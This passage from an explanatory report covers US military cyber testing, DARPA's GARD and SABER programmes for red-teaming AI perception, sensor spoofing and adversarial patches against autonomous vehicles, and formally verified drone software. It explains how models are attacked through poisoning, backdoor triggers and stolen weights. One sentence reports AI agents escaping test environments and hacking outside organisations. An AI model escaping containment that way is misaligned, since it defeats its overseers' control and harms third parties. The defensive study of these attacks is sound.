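The fiscal 2022 edition of DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, which covers 49 assessments, reports that at least two commands protected their headquarters networks so well that red teams could not break in, or move around when they were given access. The 2023 edition reports that most of the commands and services assessed had effective defences at the edge of their networks but often lacked good ones inside. Red teams that got past the edge generally succeeded.

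The Pentagon plans to address these weaknesses with zero trust, a design that checks every access request, even from inside the network. DOT&E saw benefits from partial versions in both years but had not yet seen a complete one.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes further improvement. Red teams were finding it harder to get in and to keep their access, and Navy ships were reporting more of the incidents that red teams caused. But the move to shared cloud services had concentrated the risks to several missions in the same infrastructure. Testers also tried to get into secure facilities in nine missions, and at several sites they found physical security weaknesses that made a later cyber-attack possible.

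According to the same report, DOT&E judged 6 of 12 individual weapons and other military systems survivable in fiscal 2025 (50%), compared with 40 of 132 (30%) over the previous nine years. It judged four systems not survivable and two partly survivable, mainly because of cyber weaknesses.

The rise may be due to chance. If each system still had a 30% chance of being judged survivable, six or more in a group of 12 would be judged survivable about 12% of the time. The mix of systems also changes from year to year, and survivability also covers threats such as missiles and electronic attack. The figures are therefore weak evidence of better cybersecurity.

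The trade news site ExecutiveGov reported that DOT&E had found red teams less capable than advanced adversaries in fiscal 2018. In 2022 DOT&E still called the gap large. Red teams had too few tools and too little time, and exercise organisers seldom let them cause the kind of disruption that a real enemy would. Many experienced members had left for better-paid private jobs. DOT&E concluded that defences had improved against low- and mid-level threats but were falling behind the offensive capabilities of potential adversaries.

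Longer operations help to close this gap. DOT&E ran six in fiscal 2025, in which red teams kept access to networks for extended periods and used a foothold in one region to prepare attacks in another. For some important systems, however, DOT&E still had too little evidence to reach a verdict. It could not evaluate how well the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the set of systems that US Cyber Command uses for its own operations, would withstand cyber-attack.

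### Attacks through radio signals

A radio receiver turns a signal into data, which software then acts on. An attacker may therefore be able to disrupt a weapon by transmitting data that its software handles badly. Such an attack differs from jamming and can work on a weapon with no Internet connection. Defences built for ordinary computer networks may not help.

In fiscal 2022 DOT&E reported that relatively simple attacks of this kind could cause major disruption to missions. It based this finding on its own assessments, military exercises and a small number of operational tests. In fiscal 2023 it reported critical disruptions from similar attacks. It also warned of direct attacks on data buses, the internal connections that devices in an aircraft, ship or vehicle use to exchange data. These play much the same role as the internal network through which researchers took control of the Jeep.

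One line of work concerned transponders, the radio devices aircraft use to identify themselves. DOT&E gathered two years of data on what could happen to a mission if identification became unreliable, including because an enemy had manipulated messages. It then developed ways to reproduce the effects safely in aircraft during exercises, so that crews and engineers could test countermeasures. By fiscal 2025, the work had expanded to military and civil aircraft data links.

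DOT&E has not published which systems failed, how many it tested or how close an attacker would have to be. Outsiders therefore can't check its judgement that the attacks were "relatively simple". The finding is still important because it appeared two years in a row and concerned entry points that a weapon needs to keep open. An aircraft that switched off its receivers would be safe from these attacks but would receive no signals at all. The flaws were in ordinary electronics and software, though an AI model that relied on transponder messages would also receive the false ones.

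### The cut to the testing office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff. In his memo, he cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work, which he said slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, replied that an office that small might not oversee critical programmes properly, leaving troops with untested and possibly flawed equipment.

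The published record does not yet show who was right. DOT&E's programme supported more than 70 cyber assessment events in fiscal 2025, up from 49 in fiscal 2022. But Hegseth's order came about two-thirds of the way through fiscal 2025, and separate red teams that the office helps to fund carried out the attacks. DOT&E lacked the data for a full assessment in 10 of its 28 system evaluations that year. It attributed this to the limited data available from early testing and early fielding, not to its own staffing.

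DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the 2026 report, includes a plan to study how recent cuts have affected the Pentagon's wider testing workforce and what expertise is missing. It also calls for more red teams and for testers who understand cloud systems, radio interfaces and AI. Hegseth could be right that some of the office's work is duplicative, but there could still be a shortage of these specialists.

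### When AI looks for the flaws

In September 2026 Lt. Gen. Paul Stanton, head of the Pentagon's cyber defence command, said that defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, but that an attacker with AI can now take seemingly insignificant ones and "chain them together in a meaningful way". DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, which defenders do not yet know about, had grown tenfold.

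GAO had already defined chaining in 2018, and the tester who read an administrator's password from an ordinary account was combining two weaknesses. AI reduces the work involved. If a test report lists 20 minor flaws, an attacker could use them in 380 different sequences of two (20 × 19) or 6,840 sequences of three (20 × 19 × 18). Most would fail, and a human team with 41 hours would try only the most promising. AI agents could try many more, and could start again each time the software changed.

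Better attack tools make a test's findings more useful but a pass less reassuring. Each minor flaw on the list may be part of a serious attack, so a programme that leaves 19 of 20 flaws unfixed takes a bigger risk than it did in 2018. A weapon that passes may not stay safe for long, because better tools could find what the testers missed. Past testers also mostly used low- to moderate-level techniques, and AI can give attackers with modest skills access to better ones.

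Defenders can use the same tools and have the advantage of knowing the design. They don't need to fix everything at once, because removing one essential step breaks an attack chain. But they have to install the fix before an attacker finds the flaw, which is difficult if testing an update takes months. Stanton blamed three decades of postponed maintenance and said operators could no longer put off updates.

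His tenfold figure is hard to assess because DefenseScoop's account gives no starting number, period or source for it. Nobody can count flaws that nobody knows about, so he presumably meant flaws that someone had recently discovered or used in an attack. The danger has clearly grown if attackers are using ten times as many. But if the increase is in discoveries and comes from more intensive searching with AI, the software may be no worse than before, and defenders benefit when they find a flaw first.

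DOT&E's public reports can't confirm or refute the number Stanton gave because they don't count flaws. They did find that red teams had more trouble getting in, which is somewhat reassuring, but that finding covers the year to September 2025, and AI had improved a great deal by the time Stanton spoke. The evidence for his general point is better than the evidence for the number. DefenseScoop notes that several leading AI companies had disclosed that their own agents had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. Those targets were not weapons, but the incidents show that AI agents can break into real systems.

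Using AI to test weapons has its own dangers. Stanton said he would not run an agent on his network unless its operators understood what it was doing, because changing a setting could cut off a soldier's radio in combat. GAO's examples show that even a simple scan can disable parts of a weapon. Stanton suggested trying agents on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the system, to predict their effects. Such a copy is useful only to the extent that it behaves like the original. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E was already paying for a virtual copy of some older nuclear command systems, partly so that red teams could attack it.

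Much less is public about tests in which AI is the target. DOT&E set up a working group on the subject in fiscal 2022 and held a tabletop exercise on one AI technology the following year. In October 2024 it joined an event at a Navy research centre that paired AI tools for attack with AI tools for defence. It was still developing its methods for evaluating AI in fiscal 2025. Few public documents, such as a 2025 Army memo on a new command system, cover the security of particular military systems that use modern AI.

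## Deceiving the sensors of autonomous vehicles

An autonomous vehicle steers using sensor data, so anyone who can change that data can influence where it goes. Many of the testers in GAO's audit gained access through weak passwords and unencrypted messages. An attacker can deceive a sensor without exploiting either weakness, and much of the published evidence on such attacks concerns the AI model rather than the software around it.

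### From sensor to steering

A self-driving truck on a forest track relies on three layers of software. Perception software turns sensor readings into a map of the surroundings and locates the truck on it. Planning software uses the map to estimate which ground is passable and select a route. Control software converts the route into steering, throttle and brake commands.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a slide presentation by the manager of DARPA's SABER programme, traces an attack along this chain. A red team alters sensor data, which directly affects perception and then causes errors in planning and control, even though the team has not tampered with either. If perception labels a bush as a boulder, a planner that works perfectly will still stop the truck or reroute it.

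| Sensor | What it measures | What an outsider can change |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the scene, or heat in a thermal camera | Patterns, lighting and glare |
| Radar | Echoes of its own radio pulses | Reflecting objects, false echoes |
| Lidar | Echoes of its own laser pulses | Surfaces, false light pulses |
| Satellite-navigation receiver | Arrival times of satellite signals | Interference, imitation signals |

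All four of the truck's sensors have to accept signals from outside the vehicle. Engineers can't restrict incoming light with a login, as they can the maintenance port, and an attacker within range can alter the signals without connecting to any network.

Radar and lidar find distance by timing an echo. Light and radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after one microsecond comes from an object 150 metres away. A false echo that arrives half a microsecond sooner makes the object appear 75 metres closer than it is.

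Satellite navigation also depends on timing. A receiver calculates its position by comparing signals from at least four satellites. A spoofing transmitter imitates those signals with altered timing, so the receiver calculates a wrong position that looks normal. An error of one microsecond changes the measured distance to a satellite by 300 metres. Most civil signals follow a published format and carry no proof of origin. Encryption makes military signals much harder to forge, though an enemy can still record and rebroadcast them. Software can easily reject a sudden jump of a kilometre, but a slow drift is harder to detect because it resembles ordinary sensor error.

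GPS spoofing works equally well on a vehicle with no AI. One remedy is to navigate without satellites. According to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026), vehicles from DARPA's RACER programme drove themselves over complex off-road terrain without GPS or pre-mapped routes, in demonstrations with the Army and Marine Corps. A vehicle that can do this is much less exposed to spoofing, but it depends more heavily on its other sensors and on the models that interpret their data.

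### Why a model misreads an altered object

An image-recognition model turns pixel values into a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. In the simplest kind of model, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is a pixel value and each w is a weight that the model learned in training. An attacker who changes every pixel value by a small amount ε, in the direction that raises the wrong label's score, raises that score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The colour picture described earlier has 150,528 values. If the weights' absolute values average 0.001 and ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 1.5. That can be enough to change the label, even though nobody would see the change in any one pixel.

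Modern models are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but many are similarly sensitive to small changes. An adversarial patch, such as a printed sticker, instead makes large changes in a small area. People usually notice the patch but still recognise the object. DARPA (2019) gives the common example of an altered stop sign that any driver could read but that a model classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

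These calculations assume that the pixels reach the model as the attacker planned, which seldom happens in the field. DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), lists the complications: distance, viewing angle, light, weather, glare, the movement of both vehicle and target, and the processing inside the sensor.

Distance alone can make a patch fail. If a camera's image is 1,000 pixels wide and covers a strip 20 metres across at a distance of 10 metres, a patch one metre wide fills 50 pixels at that distance. At 100 metres it fills five, too few to show a fine pattern. Seen from 60 degrees to one side, the patch looks half as wide as from the front. Dusk shifts its colours, and motion blurs its edges. A moving vehicle also takes many images of the same object, so software that tracks objects over time may discard a label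 that appears in only a few of them.

An attacker can design a pattern to work under a range of conditions, but it may have to be bigger or bolder, which makes it easier for a person to spot. Terrain can help the attacker. Bastian notes that ground vehicles follow predictable paths, whereas a drone may approach from any direction. A patch beside a narrow track may therefore need to work only when seen from one side.

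### What GARD built

DARPA's first large effort on this problem was Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019. Defences at the time protected models against specific attacks chosen in advance. The programme's web page, *GARD*, describes attacks that needed less and less knowledge of the target and became more effective against these defences. GARD aimed to develop defences that would work more broadly.

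The programme also gave researchers shared ways to test defences. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and covers altered inputs, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data. ExecutiveGov describes a public set of images of real-world adversarial patches. Shared tests matter because a defence can look strong if its inventors try it only against weak or familiar attacks.

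DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024. That March, DefenseScoop (2024) quoted DARPA's Matt Turek as saying that the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and added noise, and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office. "State-of-the-art" ranks GARD's defences against others but does not measure how often they fail. The programme did not produce the general guarantee implied by its name. NIST still reported in its 2025 catalogue of attacks that common learning algorithms lacked formal security proofs.

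### SABER and the missing red team

DARPA started its next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in March 2025. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian said there was no well-developed way to assess AI already in military use for vulnerabilities. According to Bastian's slides, the Pentagon's ordinary cyber testing has six phases that end with a full mock attack, but for AI there were only early concepts and isolated searches for flaws. The Pentagon also lacked suitable tools, attack procedures, test ranges and rules for certifying AI red teams.

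DARPA was making the case for its own programme, and its statements vary in strength. The slides state that such assessment "does not exist", while *SABER*, the programme's web page, refers to a "limited ability" to do it. DOT&E acknowledged that in fiscal 2025 it was still developing its methods for evaluating AI, which supports at least the weaker claim.

SABER is meant to produce a model for a standing AI red team. Companies develop attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories, plans and runs the exercises. Other research groups lend their vehicles as targets. DARPA hopes eventually to have a software agent that recommends which techniques to use against a given system.

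The attacks combine skills in physical manufacturing and printing, adversarial AI, cyber-attack and electronic warfare. Bastian's reason for combining them, quoted in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, is that earlier work was "overly focused on the model". His slides mark eight places to attack a drone's AI. An attacker can interfere with a sensor, corrupt the feed that carries its readings, or stage scenes that corrupt future training data. Inside the developer's systems, the attacker can poison the database or alter the model. Once the drone is in use, the attacker can degrade the data reaching the model, probe the model for information about itself, or show it a patch or a backdoor trigger.

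In an example from DARPA's SABER program, the red team prepares for one attack with another, using a cyber-attack to copy a model's learned weights, which help it design a better attack of a different kind. The team is also allowed to change the weights or the sensor input so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but not to take over the steering directly, because SABER studies only attacks that take effect through the AI. This rule isolates the risk that AI adds, but it means SABER won't show whether an enemy would find it easier to hack the steering.

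The attackers face harder conditions than in most laboratory work. They receive no passwords, pre-installed backdoors or model weights in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the exercises will compare several levels of access, from full knowledge of the model to almost none. The red team must consider the effect on several sensors and cannot assume that the vehicles' developers will train on data it has poisoned. The programme excludes language models and the development of defences, though the red team will share its findings with the developers.

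In the first of two exercises, the red team tries to reduce the average speed of an autonomous ground vehicle. The RACER vehicle discussed in the FAQ has colour cameras and lidar, and according to the call for proposals, ground vehicles are expected to carry thermal cameras, GPS and radar as well. In the second exercise, the red team tries to make reconnaissance or strike missions fail when they are flown by drones with rotors. These drones will probably have only optical and thermal cameras.

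Bastian's slides give a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. For example, if an attack cuts a vehicle's speed from 20 to 10 miles per hour, P is 0.5. If T is 0.4, C is 0.3 and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the effectiveness is 1 ÷ 0.425, or about 2.35.

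If the team then prepares the same attack in half the time, the score rises to 1 ÷ 0.375, or 2.67. This 13% improvement meets DARPA's 10% goal for the second experiment, even though the attack does not slow the vehicle any further. Readers therefore need the speeds as well as the score. For drones, the slides list the mission failure rate as the measure under attack. Taken literally, the formula would then give a red team a lower score for causing more failures.

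Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract and Lockheed Martin a $4.7 million one in February 2026. In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

DARPA has published no results from the exercises. The plan is for four months of preparation and then nine months on each type of vehicle. If the schedule began with the February contracts, the ground exercise would end around February 2027 and the drone exercise around November 2027. Much of what the red team finds may stay secret, because SABER is a classified programme and its contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

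### A robot boat off Plymouth

The fullest public test of checking sensors against each other comes from a civil project. For *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) collected data off the English coast between 2022 and 2024 using the USV Bauza, an uncrewed research boat that the University of Plymouth usually controls from shore. Their system helps the remote operator see which vessels are nearby.

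The boat had a camera, radar and a receiver for the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity, position and size by radio. AIS has no built-in security, and Walter and colleagues call false AIS signals one of the easiest attacks to develop. Each of the three sources had its own image-recognition model, which detected vessels and gave each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1.

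The defence then looked for the same vessel in the other sources, compared the positions, and compared details such as size. A buoy whose false AIS signal identifies it as an oil tanker should fail the size check because its radar echo is too small. Each check added a fixed amount to the confidence score if the detection passed and subtracted the same amount if it failed. With an adjustment of 0.2, a false ship that started at 0.5 and failed all three checks would drop to zero.

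Walter and colleagues demonstrated attacks and defences at sea, but their measurements come from recorded images. They report the average squared difference between the confidence score and the correct answer, which is 1 for a real vessel and 0 for a false one. Lower values are better.

| Test | No defence | Conventional defence | Sensors checking each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.171 | – | 0.121 |
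| Altered pixels | 0.499 | 0.195 (image compression) | 0.323 |
| Patch aimed at the camera model | 0.254 | 0.199 (training on patches) | 0.000 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.513 | – | 0.000 |
| Three false contacts | 0.645 | – | 0.514 |
| Five false contacts | 0.622 | – | 0.444 |

The checks completely defeated the patch, even though Walter and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the camera model. A patch can make the camera model falsely detect a ship, but it produces no matching radar echo or AIS message. Retraining the camera model on 197 adversarial patches helped much less and slightly reduced its normal accuracy.

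Image compression protected against altered pixels better than the new defence did, because it removes fine detail. But it was less consistent, and Walter and colleagues warn that it can erase distant boats. They altered the pixels to create false radar and AIS contacts at the same time. Their system drew all three sources into a single image, so an attacker who could change that image could falsify several sources together. The attacker would usually need access to the boat's software to do this.

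A single false contact had no effect on the defended system, but three produced a squared error of 0.514. That corresponds to a typical confidence of about 0.72 in ships that did not exist, almost the same as the undefended system's confidence in a single false ship. Walter and colleagues write that more false contacts give the checks more information. Their results do improve slightly between three contacts and five, but both are far worse than with one. A likely explanation is that false AIS and radar contacts began to confirm one another.

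The checks also increased processing time from about 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, with software the team had not yet optimised. That delay hardly matters for a slow boat, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 5.6 metres during processing instead of 2.

### When several sensors help

Sensor fusion, which combines information from different sensors, helps most when an attacker can deceive one sensor without affecting the others. A printed pattern that confuses a camera may not affect lidar, which measures shape. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of making each sensor report an obstacle that isn't there, and the two chances are independent. If the vehicle reacts only when both sensors report an obstacle, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1).

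Requiring both sensors to detect an obstacle before the vehicle reacts makes it easier to hide a real one, because the attacker has to blind only one sensor. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one works 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Designers can instead have the vehicle react to either sensor, which lowers the success rate for hiding an obstacle to 1% but raises the rate for faking one to 19%. Which rule is better depends on whether a needless stop or a collision would do more harm.

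The Plymouth system has the same difficulty. Walter and colleagues explain that it effectively ignored objects the camera saw if they were large and close enough for radar to detect but returned no echo. This is sensible when the object is a patch, but the system could also ignore a real vessel designed to avoid radar, and warships don't always broadcast their positions. The experiments tested false vessels but not attempts to hide real ones.

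Fusion also fails when the false evidence is consistent. In the Plymouth formula with an adjustment of 0.2, passing two checks and failing one raises a false ship's confidence score from 0.5 to 0.7. Walter and colleagues consider a radar decoy of the right size difficult and of little practical use. That may be true of a decoy oil tanker off Plymouth, but armies have long built full-size decoys of much smaller things, such as tanks.

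Some vehicles have few sensor readings to compare. A drone with an optical and a thermal camera can check one image against the other, but smoke or a well-placed screen may affect both. If an attacker changes the data after the vehicle has combined it, adding more sensors won't help.

### How realistic are these attacks?

Sceptics doubt that laboratory attacks on models matter much in war. Smith and Ingram argue that academic work often ignores operating conditions and that its attacks may fail in real situations. Many of the attacks also rely on detailed knowledge of the model, which an enemy may not have. DARPA treats the published success rates as an upper bound and leaves open how close real attacks would come.

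Another objection is that simpler methods may be faster and cheaper. An enemy who can stop a drone by jamming its radio link has no reason to spend months designing a patch, and a plain net or a cheap decoy may hide a target well enough. DARPA asks SABER bidders to justify the time and cost of their attacks and explain their advantages over the alternatives, so the exercises may produce some of the first useful comparisons.

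Bastian replies that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks "to cause real harm on the battlefield". A patch that fails when its designers have to guess how the model works may succeed if they first copy the model through a cyber-attack. Jamming can also enable deception. In the drone exercise outlined in Bastian's slides, electronic warfare removes the human operator's control, and the red team then manipulates the sensor data that the drone needs to operate autonomously.

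The developers of those drones are adding AI so that missions can continue when the radio link fails. The more they succeed, the less an enemy gains from jamming and the more reason it has to attack the drones' perception. Jamming would remain the cheaper choice against drones that still need an operator.

Wide reuse of a model could make an expensive attack worthwhile. DARPA (2026) describes RACER's product as a collection of algorithms, data and neural networks that users can put on any ground vehicle. An attack that costs $1 million to develop costs $100,000 per vehicle if it works on ten vehicles, but only $100 per vehicle if it works on 10,000. The attack might still fail on some vehicles if their cameras are mounted at different heights or angles. Reuse also helps defenders, because one improved model can protect the whole fleet if every unit installs it.

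Public evidence that these attacks work in the field is thin, as sceptics rightly say. DARPA set up SABER because it knew of no practical demonstration in operational settings, and the Plymouth figures come from recordings. But the lack of field evidence also makes it hard to say that a vehicle is safe. In the Plymouth team's most worrying result, a few false AIS and radar contacts were enough to mislead a system designed to catch them, without any carefully calculated pattern of pixels.

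## A helicopter rebuilt with proved software

A vehicle's sensors have to stay open to the outside world, but its designers can limit how far an attacker gets from any one entry point. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017, tried to do this with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets a written specification. The engineers who rebuilt the programme's aircraft and the red team that attacked them both published final reports.

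### Two aircraft before the work

The engineers worked on a small hobby quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017) explain in *The HACMS program* that every researcher could study the open-source quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied the methods to their own aircraft. All three managed the programme for DARPA, so they had an interest in its success.

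The programme began with an attack by a red team led by the Draper laboratory, which had six weeks with the vehicles, their documents and their source code. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, written by the developers of the programme's central piece of software, states that by 2013 the red team could have crashed the Little Bird or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack the helicopter, according to *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website.

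The helicopter has a flight computer, which keeps it in the air, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and manages the camera. The mission software was a single program of about 87,000 lines running on Linux. It had no internal barriers, so an attacker who broke into any part of it could reach the rest, and from there the flight computer.

### How the engineers rebuilt the helicopter

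The new design uses seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may use which memory and devices. Under seL4, a program needs a "capability" for everything it accesses. A capability is a token that identifies one object and what the holder may do with it, such as send it a message. A camera program with no capability for the memory that holds the encryption keys cannot read them.

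Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the builders' final report, describes changes that came in six main steps:

1. Engineers put the old mission software, Linux included, inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on top of seL4. This added no security by itself but made the next step possible.
2. They split the software into flight, camera and data-recording parts. The camera and recorder kept most of their old code, each in its own virtual machine.
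3. They rewrote the flight part in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors, such as writing past the end of a storage area.
4. They added a component that accepts commands only from an authenticated ground station, and another that checks what the station may do. A station with permission to point the camera, for example, may have no right to steer the aircraft.
5. They added a geofence, which rejects any route that leaves a set rectangle and makes the helicopter loiter if it is about to cross the edge.
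6. On the flight computer, they rewrote the code that handles outside data and follows routes. They kept the innermost control code and a commercial operating system, VxWorks.

The engineers also wrote a formal model of the parts and the permitted connections between them. Software tools checked the model for properties such as "only a station with navigation rights can send a navigation command", then generated the code that links the parts. If the model of the mission computer contains no connection between two parts, seL4 should let no data pass between them. On the quadcopter, the virtual machine with the camera software could send the rest of the aircraft only the coordinates of rectangles around detected objects.

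The helicopter kept most of its entry points, including its radio, camera and USB socket. But the radio was harder for an attacker to use, and an attacker could gain less through the camera or USB socket. In Manadhata and Wing's metric, the first change raises the effort and the second lowers the damage potential.

Boeing's own engineers did most of this work, which suggests that a manufacturer doesn't need a staff of proof specialists. They needed a new processor for the mission computer, because the old one lacked the hardware features that seL4's virtual machines depend on. Many older weapons would probably have the same problem.

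### What the proof establishes

Tests check a program on only some of its possible inputs. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion, and trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. A proof uses the code and the rules of logic to show that no input can produce a result the specification forbids, and a computer checks each step.

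The main proof about seL4 shows that its code does only what its specification allows. Further proofs show that a program can never gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it, alter data it has no permission to alter, or read another program's secrets. The proof about secrets does not cover timing, so a program may still learn something by measuring how long operations take.

The proof assumes that the hardware behaves as documented, so it does not exclude attacks that exploit faults in memory chips. The specification must also express what people want. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine instructions and has a correctness proof. In 2011 researchers found bugs in it, but only in a part the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. They then used about six years of processor time to look for errors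 in the rest and found none.

The level of proof also varied within the aircraft. Ivory prevents memory errors but does not guarantee that a program behaves correctly. Linux, VxWorks and most of the drivers that operate individual devices had no such proof.

The kernel's proof was also incomplete for the Little Bird, whose mission computer had an Intel chip. The complete chain of proofs applied only to certain ARM processors. In September 2017, seven months after the final flight, Rockwell Collins reported that the proof for 64-bit Intel processors still had open assumptions between the design and the C code. DARPA writes that attackers inside the helicopter's camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay there. That claim is too strong for the helicopter, although the design was sound and the attackers did not get out of the partition.

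### The red-team trials

The red team returned at the end of each phase, and the builders staged further attacks in two final demonstrations.

| Trial | Attackers' access | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, after 16 months | Six weeks, all source code and documents, wireless attacks only | No break-in |
| Both aircraft, end of second phase | Six weeks, all source code, then administrator rights in a Linux partition | No remote break-in and no escape from the partition |
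| Little Bird in flight, February 2017 | Infected device in the maintenance USB socket; altered camera software | Virus confined to the data recorder; geofence stopped the helicopter at the boundary |
| Quadcopter in flight, April 2017 | Control of the camera's virtual machine through Wi-Fi | Camera software crashed; flight and ground control continued |

The trial in which the red team started inside the aircraft is the most informative, because it didn't depend on keeping attackers out. The team could run any code in the Linux partition. It destroyed the quadcopter's vision software during a flight, but everything the aircraft needed to fly kept working. In the 2017 quadcopter demonstration, the operator restarted the crashed virtual machine over the secure link and restored the camera within seconds.

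Both 2017 demonstrations also showed the attack on a less protected aircraft. The same USB virus disabled the camera on a Little Bird with the old software. On a quadcopter with a flaw in its isolation, the attackers replaced the encryption keys, took control and landed it in "hostile territory". These comparisons show what isolation contributed, but the demonstrations were rehearsed and the builders had prepared for the attacks. The six-week trials are better evidence because they gave the attackers far more time than the 41 hours one team had in GAO's audit, as well as knowledge that a real enemy would have to steal.

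DARPA's case study claims that the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". Draper's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the red team's final report, is less flattering. It credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack but states that vulnerabilities remained in the final vehicles:

- One aircraft violated its geofence, because the specification did not match what people intuitively wanted from it.
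- The red team found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because the software's model of its braking was poor.
- Weaknesses remained in communications, much of which the programme had ruled out of scope.
- Some engineers misunderstood what the tools guaranteed and ended up with less security than they thought.

Draper's account deserves more weight because it comes from the people who carried out the attacks. Both accounts can be true if "hacked" means taking over the aircraft remotely, but a helicopter that leaves its permitted area has still failed at something its designers meant to guarantee.

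### Cost, drivers and sensors

The seL4 team spent about two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 more proving it correct, and nine improving the tools. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for each line of code. DARPA counts about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines as rewritten with formal methods. At seL4's rate, a full proof of those lines would run to 3.8 million lines and take 88 person-years. This is a high estimate, because Fisher and colleagues regard seL4 as unusually laborious to verify, but it explains why HACMS didn't attempt such a proof for everything. Most of the rewritten lines received lighter treatment than the kernel.

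Isolation keeps the cost down because engineers can concentrate on the parts that matter most. Later projects can also reuse the kernel, which its developers released as open source in July 2014, according to Trustworthy Systems' project timeline, *SMACCM*. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* claims that such systems can cost less than traditional testing. This is plausible only if a project can reuse the kernel and its proofs instead of producing its own.

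The added security reduced performance only slightly. A basic message between programs took 227 processor cycles on seL4, compared with 206 on a comparable kernel without a proof, and the Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

Device drivers caused more trouble than any other part of the work. Proving a driver correct requires an accurate description of the device, which manufacturers seldom supply. One faulty driver made the quadcopter fail under heavy load, and the team fixed it only two weeks before a demonstration. Another driver ran one-third slower than real time.

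Proved software still depends on accurate sensor data. The geofence compares the helicopter's position with the edges of a rectangle, and a proof can show that it does so correctly. But if an enemy spoofs the satellite signals and the aircraft accepts the false position, correct software will enforce the boundary in the wrong place. False information can also cause a loss of control. In Boeing's simulations, this could happen when the helicopter wrongly registered in mid-air that it was on the ground and switched to gentler control settings.

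The proof also does not cover jamming. The engineers proved that the quadcopter would eventually act on every valid command that reached it, but jamming can stop commands from reaching it.

### Confining a learned model

None of the HACMS evidence concerns an attack on a learned model. The quadcopter's vision software looked for objects of a chosen colour, which a programmer can specify by hand, but an engineer today would put an image-recognition model in the same place in the design.

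A proof needs a precise statement to prove. The geofence has one, with x and y as the aircraft's coordinates:

x_min ≤ x ≤ x_max and y_min ≤ y ≤ y_max

Nobody can write a similar condition for which combinations of 150,528 pixel values show a truck, which is why developers train a model instead. Researchers can prove narrower statements, such as that small changes to one image will not change the label the model gives it, but such a proof does not cover the next image the camera takes.

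Engineers can confine a model without understanding it. If the model can pass on only rectangles, an attacker who replaces the model file can send false rectangles but can't read the encryption keys or rewrite the flight software.

In one of its modes, the Little Bird helicopter circles whatever point its camera is aimed at. For a demonstration, Boeing altered the camera software to report a point on a mountain outside the geofence, and the helicopter headed there until the geofence stopped it. The camera software steered the aircraft without escaping from its partition, using a message it was allowed to send, and it could have sent the aircraft anywhere inside the geofence.

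A label such as "enemy vehicle" is harder to check than a position, which software can compare with a boundary. Confinement therefore protects the rest of the aircraft from a compromised model much better than it protects decisions that rely on the model's output. It also does not stop a painted roof from causing errors in a model that nobody has tampered with.

### After HACMS

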